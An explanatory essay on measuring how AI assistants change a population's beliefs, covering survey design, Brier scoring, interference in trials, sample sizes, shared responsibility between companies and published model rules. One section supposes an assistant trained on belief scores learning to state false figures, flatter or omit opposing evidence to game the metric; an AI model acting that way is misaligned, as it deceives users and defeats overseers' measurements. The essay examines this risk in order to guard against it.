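To measure how a year of using an AI assistant has changed what people believe, a national statistics office would first need a list of questions. Some should have known answers, such as the share of government spending that goes on pensions. Others should have answers that will only be known later, such as whether unemployment will be higher in six months. Nobody can look these up during the survey, and no model can have memorised them. The office should name in advance the source that will settle each question, and keep the questions from AI companies until the survey is over.

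The topics should match what people ask assistants about, which usage logs can help identify. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified 4.30 million public conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants and found that 3.9% involved politics. Most users in those political conversations wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion. A list of campaign claims would leave out much of what they asked about, such as how a benefit works.

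One objection is that somebody has to decide what is true on disputed questions. The office can avoid much of this problem by asking about the parts of a dispute that people can check. It can't settle whether immigration is good for the country, but it can ask how many people arrived last year, or what builders' average wages will be next spring. The opposing sides could agree beforehand on which figures to use.

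For factual disputes that remain unresolved, the office can publish the score under each possible answer. Suppose people move from 50% to 70% belief in a disputed claim after using an assistant. Their Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09 if the claim is true and worsens to 0.49 if it is false. Readers would expect the shift to improve the score only if they think the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. This way, the office doesn't have to rule on the dispute, but its main result covers only resolved questions, so an assistant could do well on that result while misleading people about the rest.

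### Whom to ask, and what to compare

The sample should come from the whole population, for example the electoral register, and not from a company's list of users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on company data to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

Each person gives a probability for each answer and explains their main reason in their own words. Paying people according to their Brier scores would encourage honest answers. People should answer most questions without an assistant and some with one. They should answer again months later because, as *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues, whether users finish a task and feel satisfied is not enough to judge a system's long-term effect on their thinking.

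As in the trials with individual users, the result depends on whether the comparison group has web search or no help at all. Comparing against a group that uses a different assistant is easiest to arrange and shows which product is better, but it can't reveal a fault that both products share. For example, if both assistants make people overconfident by 20 points, the measured difference in overconfidence is zero.

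Researchers can also compare several interventions in one trial. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compares a chatbot with static text, a set of links and a control group in India, Singapore and the United States. Only the chatbot significantly improved people's discernment relative to the control group, by 0.097 standard deviations, compared with 0.042 for the text. Judging by the uncertainty in the chatbot's result, the difference of 0.055 could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that the chatbot was better than the text. None of the three interventions significantly changed people's confidence overall.

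### Reporting the scores separately

The office should report reliability, calibration, diversity and error correlation as separate figures, because a single total would hide conflicts between them. Here are invented results for two large groups answering yes-or-no questions:

| | Web search | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 85% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.20 |
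| Overconfidence | 5 points | 10 points |
| Effective number of different reasons | 6 | 3.5 |
| Error correlation | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the group's majority is right | 91% | 83% |

(The Brier scores assume that everyone reports the average confidence, and the last row comes from a standard model of correlated votes.)

The assistant is better for people who use what they know to make their own decisions, but web search is better for a town that settles questions by vote, because the majority is then wrong about half as often. Combining these rows into one number requires choosing how much votes matter compared with private decisions, and the public may reasonably want a say in that choice.

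### Why an ordinary trial can mislead

The simplest trial gives the assistant to a random half of a town's people and compares them with the other half. This works if the assistant affects only the people who have it. When people influence one another, which statisticians call *interference*, the comparison can be badly wrong. Suppose that without the assistant 60% of people would answer a typical question correctly:

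| | People with the assistant | Others in the same town | Effect the trial reports | True effect on the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users tell their neighbours what they learned | 70% | 64% | +6 points | +7 points |
| Users stop contributing to shared sources | 65% | 55% | +10 points | 0 |

In the second row, some people in the town gain knowledge and others lose as much, so the assistant has no effect on average. Yet the benefit measured in the trial is larger than in the first row.

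The assistant may also change during the study, in which case the result is an average over versions, some of which are no longer offered. Researchers can pay for access to a fixed version, but few people may still be using it by the time they publish. Parikh and colleagues add that chatbots adapt to each user, so two people with the same version don't receive exactly the same treatment.

Comparing AI users with non-users can be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways, such as education. In an American survey of 1,163 adults that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. A population might be split equally between these two education groups, with graduates answering 70% of test questions correctly and the others 50%. Even if AI taught nobody anything, its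 users would score about 6.5 percentage points higher than non-users, because more of them are graduates.

### Towns, invitations and launch dates

Researchers have several ways around these problems, and each one answers a slightly different question:

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give access to randomly chosen towns | The total effect on a town, including its non-users | Misses effects that spread beyond the town |
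| Encourage randomly chosen people to use the assistant | The effect on people who use it because of the encouragement | These people may be unusual, and may influence others |
| Launch in some places before others | The effect on the early places | Other events may affect those places at the same time |
| Question the same people for years | How long changes last, and in whom | Users differ from non-users |
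| Analyse usage logs | What people ask, and when that changes | No non-users, and few stated beliefs |

Randomising whole towns captures the effects that users have on their neighbours. If researchers also vary the share of people in each town who get access, they can compare people without access in those towns with people in towns where nobody has it. In the interference example, that comparison would show the non-users' gain of 4 points or their loss of 5. But comparing towns would miss the effect of people abandoning a programming forum that serves the whole world, because every town would be affected. Measuring effects of that kind requires comparisons between languages or countries.

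When anyone can already use a product, researchers can't ethically or practically forbid it, but they can encourage a random half of the sample to use it, for example by offering free subscriptions. Suppose this raises the share of users from 40% to 60%, and the average belief score in the encouraged half rises by 0.4 points. If the offer affected beliefs only by getting people to use the assistant, the 20% who started using it because of the offer must have gained an average of 2 points (0.4 ÷ 0.20). The calculation doesn't measure the effect on people who would have used the assistant anyway, or on those who wouldn't use it even with the offer.

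With a staggered launch, researchers subtract the change in places that don't have the assistant yet from the change in places that do. If towns with the assistant improve by 3 points and towns without it improve by 1, the estimated effect is 2 points, provided that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the later European launch of Google's AI summaries in this way, but they measured visits to Wikipedia rather than what people believed.

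Logs of AI conversations can show a sudden change. Zu compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election. American users' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while comparable messages from other countries did not. But logs can't show beliefs that users never express, and Zu notes that these conversations aren't a random sample of AI users, let alone of citizens.

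Panels that follow the same people for a long time are expensive. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) review how researchers study long-term AI use. The controlled trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks and mostly concerned loneliness, attachment and dependence. They warn that participants drop out, that people may behave differently if they know researchers are reading their conversations, and that companies own most of the records of ordinary use. Simulated users avoid these problems, but they become less realistic over long periods and can't reveal a risk that is missing from the model's training data.

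No published trial appears to have given an assistant to randomly chosen communities and then measured what everyone in them believed. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes the nearest work, a much smaller experiment that placed a personalised bot in participants' social networks for three rounds. People in the treatment group moved closer to the truth than those in the control group. This is encouraging, but three rounds can't show whether people would stop finding things out for themselves after a year with an assistant.

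### How many people a trial would need

The effects on a whole population may be small. The estimate for persuasive assistants came to about half a point on a 100-point scale, averaged over all voters. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not. The number of people needed in each of two groups is

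n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 0.5² ≈ 56,000

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so small effects require very large samples. About 125 people per group are enough to detect the 10.6-point effect of a single persuasive conversation, but detecting the 0.19 points that might remain after several months would take about 390,000 per group.

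Randomising towns raises the required sample size further, because neighbours' answers are correlated. The multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)r, as with the effective number of opinions in a crowd, where m is the number of people interviewed in each town and r is the correlation between their answers. With 200 people per town and a correlation of just 0.01, the multiplier is 2.99, so each group needs about 169,000 people in nearly 850 towns. Interviewing more people in each town reduces the number of towns needed, but never below about 560 per group.

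Asking the same people the same questions beforehand greatly reduces the sample a trial needs. If earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with later ones, both for individuals and for town averages, adjusting for them removes 64% of the variance. The trial then needs about 20,000 people per group if it randomises individuals, or about 300 towns per group if it randomises towns. Researchers would need to recruit more to allow for dropouts.

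A trial also needs many questions, because an assistant might improve beliefs about pensions and worsen them about crime. A trial with 56,000 people per group and one question would precisely measure the effect on that question only. Suppose the assistant's effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if the researchers measured every effect perfectly, they would need about 780 questions to detect an average effect of half a point across all the subjects people ask about. No one person could answer that many, but each could answer a random 20.

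These figures are a reason to use national surveys that already exist. Parikh and colleagues suggest that health surveys should routinely ask about AI use, as they do about diet and exercise. Adding a few probability questions to a large labour or election survey would cost far less than building a new panel, although it wouldn't randomise anything.

### Holding one company responsible for a joint outcome

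If the office finds that a population has become less accurate, it still has to work out which company's assistant caused the decline, and sometimes no single company is responsible. Suppose the members of a large electorate are each right 60% of the time on their own, but 10% of them copy one assistant and 10% copy another. If only one assistant gives a wrong answer, the majority is still right. If both give the same wrong answer, only 48% of people are right (60% of the remaining 80%), so the majority is wrong.

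Either company could say that its product would have been harmless alone. But either could also have prevented the mistake by getting the answer right, so blaming each for the difference it made would count the same harm twice. The regulator could split the blame equally, but it would need to know what every other assistant was telling people at the time.

Air pollution regulation offers a better model. Regulators limit what each factory may emit, and separately measure the air that everyone breathes. If the air gets worse while every factory obeys its limit, the limits need changing, but no factory has broken the law. Similarly, a regulator could hold each company to a standard for its assistant's statements, and use population surveys to decide whether that standard is good enough. Statements are much easier to trace to one product than changes in what a population believes. Companies would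 have to share data for this to work. Parikh and colleagues want the law to require it, because companies currently control the information that outsiders need to study their products.

### Would an assistant scored on beliefs learn to manipulate people?

A more serious objection is that assistants could learn to lie if companies trained them to improve these scores. Suppose residents believe that a bypass will cost £60 million, when the true figure is £50 million. After asking an assistant, they settle on a figure halfway between its answer and their own. If the assistant truthfully says £50 million, they end up believing £55 million, but if it says £40 million, they end up with the correct figure. Training that rewards only the accuracy of the residents' final belief would therefore favour the false answer.

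The Brier score discourages some kinds of manipulation but not others. Suppose the assistant has good grounds to be 70% sure of a forecast. If it persuades the user to be 99% sure, the user's expected score is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.21 expected if the user ends up 70% sure, because lower Brier scores are better. An assistant rewarded for this score would therefore have no reason to exaggerate. But it could bring a doubtful user up to 70% by flattery, or by leaving out the opposing evidence, and get the same reward as if it had explained its reasons. And when the answers used in training are already fixed, the assistant gets the highest reward by making people certain of the listed answers, even wrong ones, so whoever wrote the list would be choosing what the public concludes.

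One reply is to use honesty to limit how an assistant may change beliefs, and to use population surveys to monitor the results but not as a training target. The assistant has to say that the cost is £50 million. If surveys show that residents still believe it is £55 million, the company may show them the council's accounts or explain why older estimates were higher, but it must not understate the cost.

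This limit may make an assistant only slightly less persuasive, since GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories almost as well when Costello and colleagues restricted it to accurate arguments. But an assistant could still mislead people with true facts that suggest something false. The honesty rule therefore has to cover what the assistant leaves out, which is harder to check than whether each statement is true.

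Monitoring may also start to act as a form of training. If a company tries 20 versions of its assistant and releases the one whose test users hold the most accurate beliefs, it has selected for whatever produced those beliefs, even if it never trained on the survey results. To reduce this risk, an outside body could run the surveys after release, with new questions each time, and check separately for deception. A version that failed the deception check would fail overall, however good its effect on beliefs.

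The honesty rule would still sometimes conflict with what is best for the community. In Zollman's model, a community can do better if some doctors keep testing a treatment that currently looks worse. An assistant could persuade them to do so by overstating the evidence for the treatment. The honesty rule forbids that, so the community might lose some of the benefit. The assistant could still tell every doctor how thin the evidence is and ask whether they would join a trial. That would probably recover much of the benefit, and the doctors would know what they were agreeing to.

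### Berker's objection to trading beliefs

Philosophers have a more general version of this worry. Selim Berker's *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (2013) criticises theories that judge beliefs by how well they promote goals such as having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. His example is a scientist, an atheist after long thought, who needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. The scientist is too poor a liar to pretend. If the scientist could come to believe in God, the grant would pay for research leading to many new true beliefs.

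Berker thinks this clearly doesn't make the belief in God reasonable. The promise of later discoveries has no bearing on whether God exists. His title adapts John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons by letting one person's gain make up for another's loss. Berker likewise objects to theories that let a gain in truth on one subject make up for an unreasonable belief about another.

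Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Jeffrey Dunn replied in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2014) that a theory can judge beliefs by their results without allowing such trades, if it counts only the direct results of the process that formed the belief. Wanting a grant is a poor way to find out whether God exists, so a belief in God formed to win a grant is unjustified, whatever the money later pays for.

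Another answer, in the case of AI, is that Goldman's approach evaluates practices, so it doesn't require each belief they produce to be justified. A statistics office can report that an assistant raised the number of people who know what a bypass costs, without claiming that all of them have good reasons for what they believe.

Neither answer fully meets the objection for someone who wants to act on the total. Suppose an assistant improves the Brier scores of 90 people by 0.10 each and worsens those of 10 people by 0.40 each. The average improves by 0.05, but that doesn't help the 10, who may be seriously harmed if they were misled about their own medical treatment. An evaluation should therefore report the average along with how many people became less accurate and on which subjects. The honesty rule also forbids deceiving the 10 even when that would help the 90, so anyone who accepts the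 rule already agrees with Berker in part.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

AI companies already publish rules on how their models should influence people. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values, which include honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it should not infer one from what a user seems to want to hear.

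*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what people "really" want or what a future society should choose. Under the new rules, the model may raise facts and consequences that a user has overlooked, but it must leave the decision to the user. Training an assistant to bring people to a list of approved beliefs would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

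Anthropic's rules deal more directly with effects on society. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude never to create a false impression, including through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis. That would rule out the selective reporting that misleads users in Chandra and colleagues' model. They point out that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect. They want it to favour approaches that help people weigh evidence well, and to avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". They think depending on an AI can be healthy if people's trust responds to how reliable it is, as with a good doctor or an encyclopedia.

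Researchers could test several of these aims with the methods in this section. To find out whether trust follows reliability, they could vary an assistant's accuracy and see whether people rely on it less when it gets worse. In the one such experiment described earlier, people relied on the assistant less only when they saw the correct answers afterwards. Researchers could also measure diversity and error correlation to see whether views were becoming more alike, and test people without the assistant to see whether they understood more on their own.

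Both companies describe how a model should behave without promising a result, and both let business customers change some defaults. A customer can ask OpenAI's model to take a side, and Anthropic generally allows operators, the businesses that build on Claude, to alter its even-handed treatment of politics within limits. A persuasive assistant could therefore operate under either set of rules if it kept to the limits on deception. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude. Anthropic also wants Claude to help build an environment in which people can trust AI appropriately. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that the constitution avoids the question of what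 happens when this conflicts with Claude's expected loyalty to the company. Questions about Anthropic's own products would be an obvious place to look for such a conflict.

### Tools for better public reasoning

AI could improve a population's beliefs as well as avoid harming them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed tools that would trace a claim to its original source or record how often a speaker's past claims proved right. A tracing tool could show that a dozen residents' posts about a bypass all repeat one chatbot's answer, so that readers count them as one estimate instead of twelve.

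Forethought argues that such tools matter most early on, because their effects could build on themselves. People who reason well find it easier to recognise good tools and sources, and people with poor information find it harder. Forethought thinks this could make a population's beliefs either better or worse. Yang and colleagues argue that better AI design will need support from changes to institutions and incentives. Many people don't consult sources to check what they already believe, and a tool used mainly by people who are already careful would improve the population's beliefs very little.

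A record of speakers' accuracy also raises again the question of who decides what is true, though this is less of a problem if the record covers only forecasts and figures that anyone can check later. The developers could launch the tool in randomly chosen towns first and survey users and non-users in all of them. They would need to measure whether people make the same errors, as well as how accurate they are, because everyone might come to rely on the same tool.
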